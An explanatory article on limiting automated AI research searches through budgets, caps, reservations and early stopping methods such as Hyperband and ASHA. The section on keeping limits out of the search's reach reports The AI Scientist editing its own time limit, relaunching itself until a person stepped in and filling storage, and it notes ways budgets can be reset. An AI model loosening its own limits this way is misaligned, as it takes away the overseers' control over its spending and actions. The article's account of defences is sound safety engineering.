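# Limiting automated search: compute budgets, review points and stopping rules

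## Automated search and the limits that can be set on it

In automated search, a machine proposes candidates, scores them, and uses the scores to choose what to propose next. The candidates may be designs for neural networks, computer programs, mathematical constructions or whole experiments. White, Safari and colleagues (2022) trace the automated design of neural networks back to the late 1980s in *Neural Architecture Search*. Language models have since extended automated search to almost anything that a computer can write down and test. Most of these systems have no natural end and keep proposing candidates for as long as somebody pays for the computing. People therefore limit how long a search runs, how many lines of inquiry it follows at once and how much it spends, and they set points at which a person or a program reviews the work.

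### The loop

Every automated search system repeats four steps. It proposes a candidate, has an evaluator (a test, an experiment or a judge) score it, records the result, and uses some rule to pick from the record what to build on next. A trial is the proposal and evaluation of one candidate. A run is one search from start to finish, usually made up of many trials.

Autoresearch, a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, is a convenient small example. It lets a language model edit the training script of another, much smaller language model, run it and read the result. Each training run lasts exactly five minutes, whatever the edits, according to Garry's List, in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*. The score, where lower is better, is always validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode a byte of text it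 has not seen.

Suppose the script starts with a score of 1.000, where lower is better. The agent raises the learning rate, trains for five minutes and measures 0.994. It saves the change, and the new script becomes the incumbent, the best candidate found so far. Next it widens the network and measures 1.003, so it restores the incumbent and tries something else. If a trial crashes, the agent attempts a few repairs and then drops the idea. In *karpathy/autoresearch*, charleslow summarises this procedure from the program's instruction file. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy left the agent running for two days, during which it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Together, these sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

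### Three families of system

Neural architecture search automates the choice of a network's layers and connections. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used one network, the controller, to design another through a sequence of choices for each layer, such as filter height, filter width and number of filters. Their system trained each design for 50 passes through CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, then measured its accuracy on 5,000 images held back from training. The reward R was the cube of that accuracy. The controller adjusted its parameters along (R − b) ∇ log P(a), where P(a) is the probability it had given to design a, and b is a running average over earlier designs. Designs that scored above the average became more likely, and the rest less likely. The search trained 12,800 networks.

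FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, search among programs that a language model proposes. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents the loop in six lines of code. The system draws a parent program and a few others from a database, builds a prompt from them, has the model write edits, applies them, runs the evaluator, and stores the child program with its scores. FunSearch evolved single functions of up to 20 lines and used millions of samples from its model, while AlphaEvolve evolves whole files and needs only thousands of samples.

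The program evolved for a mathematical problem is often itself a search procedure. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) gave each such program a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far, and scored it by the best object it produced. One slow call to a language model can then lead to millions of fast trials.

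Autoresearch belongs to the third family, research agents that choose their own experiments. Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered older methods of automated machine learning. According to Kahn, Karpathy replied that architecture search was far weaker, because in autoresearch a language model writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and has access to the internet. The difference matters for setting limits because an agent that may rewrite any of the 630 lines in Karpathy's code has no fixed list of options to exhaust, whereas Zoph and Le's controller chose filter heights from 1, 3, 5 and 7.

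### Horizon, breadth and cost

The horizon of a run is how long it may continue, measured in trials, steps or time. Breadth is how many runs, branches or candidates the search pursues in parallel. Cost is how much the whole search consumes, measured in a stated unit, and the budget is the most it may consume.

Five-minute trials come to 12 an hour, so an eight-hour night of autoresearch has a horizon of 96 trials. Its breadth is one, and on a single GPU (the kind of chip that trains neural networks) it costs eight GPU-hours. In general

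budget = number of runs × trials per run × cost per trial.

If a budget of eight GPU-hours is split equally among four independent runs of five-minute trials, each run ends after 24 trials. Changing the length of a trial changes how many fit in the same budget. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, tried autoresearch on company data, and Kahn reports 37 experiments overnight and a 19% gain in performance. If those experiments ran for eight hours in total, each took about 13 minutes.

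The equation is exact only when every trial costs the same. It also treats trials as interchangeable, which they are not. Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong language model with one that cost roughly 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. On an easy inequality, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but still cost much less overall. On a harder problem involving Nikodym sets, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions.

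Trials that run in parallel cannot use one another's results. Zoph and Le trained 800 networks at a time, so their 12,800 trials amounted to only about 16 successive rounds. The 96 trials of the autoresearch night ran one after another, so each could use the results of all those before it. Georgiev and colleagues varied the number of parallel threads in AlphaEvolve from 2 to 20 and found, in noisy data, that 20 threads beat the published bound much sooner but used more model calls in total. Running many threads therefore makes sense when time is the tighter limit, while running fewer threads for longer is better when money is short.

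### Why the task supplies no stopping point

Some searches finish, either because they reach a known goal or because the space of candidates is small enough to exhaust. FunSearch looked for an admissible set, a certain collection of vectors whose full size mathematicians can calculate beforehand. That size was 3,003, and two of five runs reached it, according to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). As an example of a small space, one benchmark for architecture search contains 423,624 designs, few enough for its makers to train them all.

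An open-ended search has neither kind of ending. It has no known best answer and often no agreed measure of progress. For example, the best known method for multiplying two 3×3 matrices uses 23 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve also arrived at 23. When Novikov and colleagues wrote, nobody knew whether 22 was possible, so a run at 23 could have been finished or stuck, and its scores would have looked the same. For 4×4 matrices, the record was set at 49 in 1969, and a search that stopped there would have seemed complete for 56 years, until AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

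The size of a search space has the same effect. White and colleagues count about 10¹⁸ architectures in one popular search space and 10³⁵ in another. At one architecture per second, searching all of the smaller space would take more than 30 billion years. Nobody could complete such a search, which is presumably why their definition of architecture search includes a budget: given a search space, a dataset, a training procedure and a budget t, find within t the architecture with the highest validation accuracy.

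When the system also picks its own questions, someone has to decide whether to measure progress by novelty, surprise or usefulness. A search that has stalled on one of these measures may still be improving on another.

Autoresearch shows how easily a limit on each trial can be mistaken for a limit on the whole search. Its code enforces a five-minute limit on each trial, but the total compute is still unlimited if nothing caps the number of trials. According to charleslow's summary, the instructions tell the agent never to stop, although an analyst whom Kahn cites describes the same file as including a criterion for when to stop looping.

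### What the first architecture searches cost

In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) report that the earlier search by Zoph and Le used 800 GPUs for 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. (Their footnote labels the figure GPU-hours, but 800 times 28 gives GPU-days.) That is an average of 1.75 GPU-days for each of the 12,800 networks tried. The newer search used 500 GPUs for four days. It needed less compute mainly because it looked for a small building block, or cell, and stacked copies of it, whereas the earlier search designed the whole network.

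The larger fall came from reducing the computation needed to evaluate each candidate. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) observed that the existing method trained every candidate to convergence, kept only a performance score and discarded the trained weights. In their method, ENAS, every candidate is part of one large network and uses that network's weights, so no candidate has to be trained from scratch.

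*DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) replaces separate candidates during the search with a single network in which each connection carries a blend of all the permitted operations. Operation o has weight exp(α_o) / Σ exp(α_o′), where the sum runs over all permitted operations. Gradient descent on the validation loss adjusts the α values, alternating with ordinary training of the network's weights. At the end, the method keeps the most heavily weighted operations and discards the others.

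| Search | GPU-days | Test error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 22,400 | 3.65% |
| Zoph and colleagues (NASNet-A) | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B, an evolutionary search, as listed by Liu and colleagues | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| Pham and colleagues (ENAS) | 0.45 | 2.89% |
| Liu and colleagues (DARTS) | a few | 2.76% |

All the entries except the first also use cutout, a training trick that lowers the error by itself, so the first row looks worse than it should. A year later, the search in *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) took about 0.17 GPU-days, down from 22,400 by a factor of roughly 130,000, although faster chips account for part of the drop. Some of the saved compute was also used to run more searches. Results from DARTS depended on the random starting point, so Liu and colleagues ran it four times and kept the best cell. The search time they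 report leaves out the extra GPU-day that this selection took.

The early searches may have gained little from their heavy use of compute. Zoph and colleagues found that picking cells at random from their search space did only slightly worse than their trained controller, and concluded that the space itself was well built. Pham and colleagues reported a larger gap, with 6.77% error for a random pair of cells and 3.54% for the pair ENAS found, but they drew only one random pair, which is a much weaker baseline than the best of many draws. The comparison with random search is the relevant one for setting budgets, and it suggests that a good share of those 2,000 GPU-days produced only a small improvement.

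### Reasons to set a limit

Expense is still a reason to limit automated search, because people tend to use what they save to run harder evaluations. Novikov and colleagues estimate that AlphaEvolve needs so few samples that it can use around 100 compute-hours to evaluate each candidate. A thousand such candidates would use 100,000 compute-hours. By contrast, Georgiev and colleagues spent only a few dollars on model calls to beat the published bound on their easy inequality.

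FunSearch falls in between. Its supplement estimates that an experiment of two million programs costs $800 to $1,400 and uses 15 GPUs and five CPU servers for two days. But only 4 of 140 runs found the record cap set in eight dimensions, a set of 512 grid points with no three in a line. If those runs each cost about as much as the estimate, each success cost about $28,000 to $49,000.

Another reason is that people often discover what they want only by seeing what the search returns. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts working with AlphaEvolve, who spent many months revising their goals and uncovering constraints they had not stated. An unattended run keeps optimising the first version of the goal. It may also exploit the evaluator, which Akhbari (2026) calls the component most exposed to gaming in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, since the system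 directly optimises this stand-in for true quality. Karpathy is more relaxed about supervision and expects that in future "humans (optionally) contribute on the edges".

A longer search also makes the result less trustworthy. Every score includes some luck, and the best of many scores tends to include more, so the chance that the winner is a fluke grows with the number of trials.

### A fixed budget or a rule

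A fixed budget is set before the first trial and does not change with the results, whereas a stopping rule uses the results so far to determine whether the search continues. Akhbari treats the hard budget, in tokens, dollars, time or operations, as part of the problem, and the stopping policy as part of the system that works on it.

Suppose the autoresearch score falls quickly for 40 trials and then does not move for the next 40. A budget of 96 pays for the last 16 regardless. A rule that weighs each further trial against its cost would continue only while

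v × E[improvement from the next trial] > c,

where c is the price of five GPU-minutes and v is what a unit of improvement is worth to whoever pays. Such a rule might well stop at trial 80. It might equally carry on past 96 if the score were still falling, where the budget would cut the run off in the middle of its progress.

The stopping rule is harder to apply than a budget, although it looks clearly better, because it needs two numbers that an open-ended search does not supply. These are the value of an improvement and the amount of improvement still to come, which is hard to estimate in the kind of problem where 49 multiplications could look final for 56 years. A budget needs only a counter, and methods such as successive halving can spend a fixed total selectively by dropping weak candidates early. A search can easily use both, so that the rule may end the run early and the budget limits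 how long it can last.

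## Measuring and enforcing a budget

Whoever sets a budget must first choose its unit, usually trials, model calls, tokens, GPU-hours, dollars or clock time. Each unit leaves out part of what a search consumes, so a system can appear to use few resources by one measure and many by another.

### Trials, proposals and model calls

Trials are the easiest unit to count. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam et al., 2026) compares six AI research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks and allows each agent 100 steps per run. A step is one execution of the task's validation command. Model calls for generating ideas, keeping a journal or editing code do not count as steps, so the budget does not limit how long an agent can deliberate between experiments. A step that crashes or times out still counts.

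This makes the comparison fair to agents that think a lot, but the step count doesn't show how much compute that thinking uses. Over the same 100 steps, the agents averaged between 0.93 million and 2.29 million tokens per run, while their average running times only ranged from 27 to 32 hours. The agents also rank differently by tokens than by time. AIDE was the fastest of the six but used the second-most tokens. The second version of The AI Scientist was the slowest, although it used 18% fewer tokens than AIDE.

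*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), an IBM study of three strategies for evolving programs, counts proposals rather than raw model calls. Each strategy gets 8,000 proposals per task, split into 40 runs of 200. One of the strategies, EvoX, also evolves the rule by which it selects programs to build on, and any model calls used for this do not count toward the budget.

A proposal can also be almost any size. In *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026), an agent spends up to an hour writing and running its own search code to produce one proposal, and each problem receives at most about 15 proposals. It is impossible to tell from the counts alone whether 15 of these proposals use more or less compute than 8,000 of the IBM kind.

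Counting model calls does account for deliberation, but a call can be short or very long. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, mostly from public bug reports. Khan looked specifically for failures, so the count doesn't show how common they are. One entry in the wider catalogue describes a single call that consumed up to two million tokens. In Khan's test with a $0.0054 cap, limits on the number of calls or steps allowed overshoots as high as 1,395% of the cap.

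### Tokens and dollars

Tokens measure the length of calls, but most agents send the whole conversation to the model again at every turn. If each of 100 turns adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5.05 million tokens

in total, although the conversation is only 100,000 tokens long at the end. A cap on all tokens therefore falls hardest on long conversations, whether or not they are expensive.

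Tokens often differ in price, because providers charge much less for input that they have stored from an earlier call. Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's framework for evaluating AI models and agents. Its documentation page *Setting Limits* gives example prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5 of $10 per million output tokens, $2 per million fresh input tokens and $0.10 per million stored ones, a hundredfold range. Inspect therefore lets users cap output tokens alone, or a weighted mix such as 0.1 × input + output. A token cap, however it is weighted, doesn't include the cost of running the evaluator.

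Dollars measure model calls and computing on one scale, provided all the costs are included. Ganesan lists $9.47 of model usage for a search that trained small language models. A footnote adds $25 or more for GPU time, so the main figure covers little more than a quarter of the bill. The totals also exclude what some sessions spent before they were cut short, which the system had not recorded, and the operator's work, which included writing the verifiers and updating the notes between sessions. Dollar figures also go out of date, since the same search costs less after a price cut.

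### GPU-hours and clock time

GPU-hours suit searches that mostly train networks, but they leave out payments to model providers and count an hour on an old chip the same as an hour on a new one. Limits on particular chips can also fail. According to SchedMD's *Resource Limits*, the documentation for the cluster scheduler Slurm, a limit on one type of GPU does not apply to a job that requests a GPU without specifying a type, even if the job receives that type.

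Slurm can also let recorded usage decay over time, which turns a cap on total usage into a cap on the rate. With a limit of 1,000 GPU-hours and a half-life of seven days, a search can use about 1,000 × ln 2 / 7 ≈ 99 GPU-hours a day indefinitely. This is a sensible way to share a cluster, but it does not stop an open-ended search.

Clock time matters to somebody waiting for an answer, but it doesn't measure how many GPUs are running. A day-long run takes one day of clock time whether it uses one GPU or 800. Clock time also includes time when nothing happens. Docker's *Budget*, the documentation for a tool that runs agents, describes a time limit that counts only the agents' working turns. Docker explains that otherwise a two-minute budget would run out while the user was on a coffee break.

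Another drawback of limiting each trial by clock time is that results depend on the hardware. A faster GPU completes more training in five minutes, so the design that performs best on one machine may not do so on another.

Most searches need a budget in more than one unit. It is reasonable to cap dollars for the whole search and clock time for each trial, and to report the number of trials and tokens so that others can compare searches.

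### Hard caps, soft caps and what comes back

A hard cap stops spending, while a soft cap only sends a warning. *Set limits*, the documentation for Manifest, a service that meters agents, describes rules that can send an email when spending crosses a threshold, refuse further requests, or do both.

The faster a search spends, the less useful a warning is. Suppose the cap is $1,000 and the warning email goes out at $800. A search that spends $50 an hour leaves four hours to react, while one that spends $400 an hour leaves 30 minutes. A soft cap alone barely limits a search that runs overnight. Khan records a case involving a loop in which one user's coding agent spent $235 over four days.

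Most searches need a cap on each trial as well as one on the whole run, so that one hung experiment cannot use up the entire budget. Ganesan's system stops each proposal at $4 by default. It also has a separate budget for the session and launches no new proposals once that is spent.

Limits on single trials can add up to more than their designer intended. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes a version of The AI Scientist that plans up to five experiments per idea, tries to repair each failed experiment up to four times and sets a two-hour timeout. If the timeout restarts with every attempt, one idea can take 50 hours (5 experiments × 5 attempts × 2 hours). The paper's more open-ended version allows one hour per experiment, and its last two stages end when they have used up their compute budget.

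A search stopped at a hard cap can return only what it has saved. *CodeScientist* (2025) describes a system that ends an experiment after two hours but returns whatever files the experiment has written by then. The agent is instructed to respond to the limit by using less data rather than by changing the method. Ganesan's agents must keep their current best solution in a set folder, because the cap can end their work at any turn. A search that saves its best solution this way loses only the trial in progress when it is stopped.

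A search can use part of its budget and get nothing in return. In the benchmark *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), where agents order simulated experiments, each reply has a maximum length. If a reply reaches the maximum and is cut off, the system skips it but still counts it against the budget. This happened in 5 of 540 episodes.

### Why checking after spending overshoots

The cost of a trial is often unknown until the trial ends. The simplest rule compares recorded spending with the cap and starts another trial if there is anything left. Take a cap of $1,000 and 20 parallel trials of up to $5 each. When the record stands at $999, 19 trials are still running and have not reported their costs. The rule sees one dollar left and starts a twentieth. If all 20 cost the full $5, the search ends at

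$999 + 20 × $5 = $1,099.

With a cap C, n parallel trials and a maximum cost m per trial, spending can reach almost C + n × m. The overshoot does not depend on the size of the cap, so the same search with a cap of $50 could spend nearly three times that amount.

Overshoot also occurs within a trial, when a single model call exceeds the budget. Khan tested two common tools that track dollars and found that both check spending after each call returns, so they let one call go over the cap and refused the next.

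Parallel agents that share a budget can overspend it even when each agent obeys the rule. If two agents both read that $10 is left before either records any spending, each can spend $10, for a total of $20. In Khan's test of this situation, a program without protection overspent in all 30 runs. With a lock, which lets only one agent at a time read and update the balance, the program overspent in none of 30 runs.

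### Reserving the worst case

The cure is to set aside the maximum cost of a trial before it starts. A trial may begin only if

recorded spending + reservations of running trials + m ≤ C.

When the trial ends, the system records its actual cost and releases the rest of the reservation. In the example, 19 running trials hold $95 in reservations, so at $999 of recorded spending the sum would be $1,099 and the system would refuse to start another trial. With 19 trials running, it would have started refusing as soon as recorded spending passed $900.

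This safeguard can leave part of the budget unused. Suppose the trials actually cost $2 each. If the search ends at the first refusal, it has recorded $902 in spending, the 19 running trials add $38, and $60 of the budget is left over. If it instead waits for reservations to be released, it can continue until less than $5 remains, but it slows down near the end because fewer and fewer trials can run in parallel.

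The waste grows when the worst case is far above the typical case. This happens with model calls because the reservation has to cover the longest reply the model may give, and most replies are much shorter. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. At five times, a 25-cent call needs a reservation of $1.25, so it cannot start when only a dollar is left. A method that learns from earlier calls reduced the median reservation to 2.1 times the actual cost. Counting tokens with the provider's own tokenizer brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added roughly one to two seconds per call.

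A reservation protects the cap only if a call cannot cost more than the amount reserved. According to Khan, calls to reasoning models can exceed that amount because providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the caller's output limit does not cover. For those models, Khan recommends using the provider's own reasoning controls as the main limit.

Crashes also make a budget hard to enforce, because it may be unclear afterwards whether the work took place. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a design for software that runs long-lived agents, releases the reservation if the work never started and counts the maximum as used if the outcome is unclear. This can waste some of the budget but cannot cause an overrun.

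Cluster schedulers have long used the same idea, treating a job's declared time limit as its worst case. By default, Slurm starts jobs as long as recorded usage is below the limit and kills running jobs when usage reaches it. This avoids most of the overshoot but loses unfinished work. Slurm's "safe" option starts a job only if the remaining allowance is enough to complete it. Another setting counts the full time limits of running jobs against a group's allowance, so a user who requests 24 hours for a two-hour job reserves 12 times what the job needs.

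### Keeping the limit out of the search's reach

This arithmetic is useless if the search can change the limit. The best-known case is the first version of The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI released in 2024 to automate machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. When its experiments hit the time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

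*The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that its system ran with minimal sandboxing (isolation from the rest of the computer). In one run, the experiment code kept relaunching itself until a person intervened. In another, the system saved a copy of its model at every update step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. A time limit does not limit processes or disk space, so the paper also recommends containers and storage limits.

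A search that keeps whatever raises the score can loosen its own time limit, even if the agent does not want more time, because a looser limit usually raises the score. Suppose the five-minute limit in autoresearch were in the script that the agent edits. Changing it to ten minutes would probably improve the score, since the model would train for longer, and the loop would keep the change like any other improvement.

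*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) runs each experiment in its own container, which is limited to 8 GB of memory and has a default timeout of five to ten minutes. By default, it cuts off the network before the experiment starts. It checks the code for forbidden calls, such as those that launch other programs.

Enforcing a budget is harder in Ganesan's system, because the agent is allowed to rewrite its own prompts, tools and procedures. The budget code therefore sits in a kernel, a part of the program that the agent cannot change. The kernel records tool calls directly instead of relying on the agent's report. It also rejects any rewrite that raises the system's cost to more than 1.5 times its previous level. The system tried once to adopt a playbook it had written for itself, and the attempt failed because of the cost.

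A search can still exceed its budget when the counter is outside the code it can edit. Docker keeps its counters in memory, so restarting the program gives the agents a fresh budget even when they resume an old conversation. Docker's budget also does not cover agents that run through an external harness. A search that can restart its own harness, or start a different one, needs a limit it cannot change, such as a cap enforced on the provider's servers. Khan notes that code on the user's side cannot bypass such a cap, but a cap at one provider cannot limit total spending across several.

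### The limits in Inspect

Inspect offers a fairly complete set of limits. Users can set them for a sample (one attempt at one task), for a block of code or for a single agent.

| Limit | What it counts | When Inspect checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Clock time | Continuously; it cancels the work at the next point where the code can pause |
| Working time | Clock time minus waiting | Periodically, for example at model calls |
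| Messages | All messages in a conversation | At model calls and when the conversation changes |
| Turns | Replies generated by the model | After each reply |
| Tokens | All tokens, output only or a weighted mix | At model calls |
| Cost | Dollars, from token use and a price list | At model calls |

The token limit applies to the total across calls, and a separate setting limits the length of a single reply. The documentation doesn't mention reserving part of the budget before a call starts, so a call that begins just under the token or cost limit can presumably end above it. Limiting the length of each reply as well keeps that overshoot small.

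Working time excludes time spent waiting for a busy provider or a person's approval. It can also miss work, such as background processes that the agent starts in its sandbox, so a sample can run far past its working limit. UK AISI therefore advises users to always set a clock limit too. Its example allows 10 minutes of working time, 30 minutes of clock time and 3 minutes for any single command.

Nested limits on tokens, turns and cost all apply at once, so an inner block of code cannot use more than remains under the outer limit. Only the innermost message limit applies, however, and an inner block can remove the limit altogether. The cost limit cannot be used unless the user has supplied prices for every model, which is safer than treating an unknown price as zero.

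When a sample reaches a limit, Inspect ends it and scores whatever output exists, nearly always as incorrect. If the limit is set on an agent that another agent uses as a tool, the calling model receives a message about the limit and the sample continues. This distinction is easy to get wrong in code. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a 31 October fix that makes a limit on certain agents in a sandbox end only the agent, not the whole sample.

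In Inspect, model calls by monitors that watch the agent or by models that approve its actions do not count against the agent's budget. Closer supervision therefore does not shrink that budget, but the reported cost of a sample can exceed its cap. Whoever funds the run has to budget for the monitoring separately.

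## Stopping weak candidates early

A search with an overall cap still needs a way to divide its budget among candidates. Most candidates are poor, and many look poor long before their trials end. A search can stop those trials early and give the remaining compute to other candidates. The best-known methods for this come from hyperparameter tuning, the search for good training settings such as the learning rate. They suit any search whose trials produce a usable score partway through.

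### Cheap stand-ins for a full trial

Fidelity is how closely a reduced evaluation approximates the full one. If a full trial trains a network for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), a low-fidelity trial might train it for 10 epochs, use a tenth of the data or train a smaller network. Autoresearch stays at low fidelity throughout, training a small model for five minutes per candidate. Successive halving and similar methods instead start candidates at low fidelity and raise it only for those that do well.

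A low-fidelity trial often saves less time than expected, because loading the data and setting up the model can take as long as in a full trial. In *Hyperband*, Lisha Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) found that using an eighth of the data made training at least three times faster on only 21 of 117 datasets.

The stand-ins that need the least compute involve no training. *RANK-NOSH* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared several scores for untrained networks with the accuracy of the same networks after full training. One score adds up the size of the initial weights. Its rank correlation with final accuracy (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.76 across a benchmark of 15,625 designs, but only 0.37 among the best 1%. Another score's correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.13. Scores like these can weed out bad designs but are little use for ranking good ones. Picking the top scorer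 from 1,000 designs gave a worse result than random search with real training.

Evaluating candidates with shared weights, as in ENAS, is also a low-fidelity method. According to Wang and colleagues, it tends to be biased towards wide, shallow networks and operations that have no parameters to train.

### Successive halving

Successive halving began in 2013 as a method for finding the best of several options from noisy measurements. Each option had a fixed average, so more measurements gave a better estimate. During training, however, a network's loss approaches its final value at a speed nobody knows beforehand. Jamieson and Talwalkar showed in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) that the method also works in this setting.

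The algorithm takes a number of candidates n, a starting amount of training r, a maximum R and a reduction factor η:

1. Draw n candidates and train each for r units.
2. Rank them by validation score.
3. Keep the best 1/η and drop the rest.
4. Multiply the training per candidate by η and repeat, until the survivors have had R units.

The original version dropped half the candidates each time, so η was 2. Lisha Li and colleagues recommend setting it to 3 or 4 and report that results depend little on the choice.

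With 81 candidates, a reduction factor of 3 and a maximum of 81 units, the rounds are as follows.

| Round | Candidates | Units each | Cost if training restarts | Cost if training resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 | 54 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 54 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 | 54 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 | 54 |
| Total | | | 405 | 297 |

Resuming uses less compute because a candidate that has already trained for one unit needs only two more to reach three. Training all 81 candidates in full would take 81 × 81 = 6,561 units, 16 times as many as restarting and 22 times as many as resuming.

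The first cut removes two thirds of the candidates after one unit, about 1% of a full trial. It accounts for about 70% of the saving and much of the risk. The calculation leaves out startup overhead. The bracket contains 121 separate training sessions, so an overhead of one unit per session would raise the total from 297 to 418 units.

### Many candidates or long trials

In successive halving, someone must choose the number of candidates. A search with a budget of 405 units could try 81 candidates at an average of five units each, or five candidates at 81 units each, and it is not obvious which is better.

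How long trials need to run depends on how soon differences between candidates become clear. Suppose two candidates would end at losses of 0.30 and 0.34. The gap is 0.04, so their order is certain only once each is within 0.02 of its final loss. Short trials are enough, and trying many candidates is worthwhile, if training settles quickly or the candidates differ widely. If training settles slowly or the candidates are close together, short trials eliminate them almost at random.

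Hyperband hedges by running successive halving several times with different starting points, which Lisha Li and colleagues call brackets. The number of brackets is s_max + 1, where s_max is log R to the base η, rounded down. Each bracket has a budget of roughly B = (s_max + 1) × R. For each s from s_max down to 0, the bracket starts with

n = (B / R) × η^s / (s + 1) candidates, rounded up, at r = R / η^s units each.

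For R = 81 and η = 3, this gives five brackets.

| s | Candidates × units each, round by round | Total units |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 × 1, 27 × 3, 9 × 9, 3 × 27, 1 × 81 | 405 |
| 3 | 34 × 3, 11 × 9, 3 × 27, 1 × 81 | 363 |
| 2 | 15 × 9, 5 × 27, 1 × 81 | 351 |
| 1 | 8 × 27, 2 × 81 | 378 |
| 0 | 5 × 81 | 405 |

The original paper's example starts the three middle brackets with 27, 9 and 6 candidates, which does not match the paper's own formula. The last bracket eliminates no candidates early, so it is plain random search. In total, Hyperband tries 143 candidates using 1,902 units if training restarts each round. Training them all in full would take 11,583 units, so hedging across brackets reduces the saving from a factor of 16 to a factor of about 6.

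In a small test on handwritten digits, the best bracket was s = 3, and Hyperband, which runs every bracket, did nearly as well without anyone having to choose the best one in advance. On three larger image datasets, Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than random search. But repeating only the most aggressive bracket did better than Hyperband on two of those datasets and nearly tied for first on the third. Running every bracket is therefore worthwhile on an unfamiliar problem, but someone who has run several similar searches can drop the brackets that never give the best result.

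Hyperband also needs a maximum R, and an open-ended search may not have an obvious one. Lisha Li and colleagues describe a version that keeps doubling the budget and raises the maximum along with it. On one of the image datasets, it performed worse than the ordinary version with the same total budget because it also had to find a suitable maximum.

The method also works when a trial is something other than training an image classifier. In *ECODE*, Nagiredla, Karimpanal and colleagues (2023) searched for robot bodies, evaluating each one by training a controller to move it. With the same number of simulated steps, Hyperband's best two-legged walker scored 429 on average, against 138 for random search. Their own method, which shares one controller among all the bodies, reached 3,297. Sharing the controller can make a bad body with long training look better than a good one with short training.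 They reduced this bias by running the brackets in reverse, starting with the longest trials.

### Promoting candidates without waiting

Each round of successive halving lasts until its slowest trial finishes, so a single crashed trial can hold up the whole search. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that machines sit idle if they finish early, because the algorithm cannot rank the trials until all of them are done.

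*A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Liam Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) introduces the asynchronous version, ASHA. It treats increasing amounts of training, such as 1, 3 and 9 units, as rungs of a ladder. Whenever a machine becomes free, ASHA searches the rungs from the top down for a candidate that is among the best 1/η of those measured on its rung so far and has not yet moved up. If there is one, the machine trains it to the next rung. Otherwise, it starts a new candidate on the bottom rung.

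*Optimizing Hyperparameters with Conformal Quantile Regression* (2023) points out that with η = 3, promotion can start as soon as three candidates have finished. If their losses are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, the one at 0.7 moves up at once. This is a mistake if most of the later candidates are better. Liam Li and colleagues expect about √n such mistakes among n candidates on the bottom rung. That would be 9 out of 81, or 100 out of 10,000, so the waste matters less as the search grows.

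In a search for image networks using 16 machines, ASHA found a network with less than 10% error nearly twice as fast as the synchronous version. Its final networks were also slightly better on average (3.24% error against 3.42%). ASHA saves waiting time rather than compute per candidate, so it helps most when trials differ greatly in length. In another test, where a full trial took 30 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 27 minutes, ASHA clearly outperformed the synchronous version.

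To resume a promoted candidate exactly where it stopped, Liam Li and colleagues save the network's weights and the state of the optimiser, the random number generators and the process that feeds in the data, because the weights alone are not enough.

ASHA limits each candidate but not the search as a whole, because it can always add another candidate to the bottom rung. ASHA's designers used a fixed number of candidates as the stopping criterion in a commercial tuning service. They reasoned that users may not know enough to set a time limit or a target score.

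### Judging one candidate at a time

The median stopping rule can be applied at any step, without rungs. It stops a candidate whose best score so far is worse than the median of the earlier candidates' average scores up to that step. Suppose three earlier candidates averaged accuracies of 45%, 50% and 60% over their first three epochs. The median is 50%, so a new candidate whose best accuracy by its third epoch is 48% stops, while one that has reached 52% continues. The rule is fairly lenient because it compares a candidate's best score with averages that include the others' weak first epochs.

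Ray, an open-source library for running jobs on many machines, includes the rule. By default, the rule applies to a candidate only after 60 seconds and needs at least three other candidates to compute the median. A minute is very little for a network that trains all day, so users with long training runs should raise the 60-second setting.

The rule comes from Vizier, Google's internal tuning service. Liam Li and colleagues put the speedup from Vizier's stopping rules at about threefold, compared with tenfold or more for successive halving. They were presenting a rival method, but a rule that stops only candidates below the median should save less.

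A third approach predicts a candidate's final score. Baker, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerating Neural Architecture Search Using Performance Prediction*, trained 100 candidates in full and fitted a regression model to them. Its inputs were the accuracies so far, how quickly they were changing, the size of the network and the training settings. Given the first quarter of the learning curve, the model explained between 92% and 98% of the variation in final scores on four sets of networks. Most of its predictive power came from the partial curve, although for one set of image networks of very different depths, the number of layers and weights alone explained 84% of the variation.

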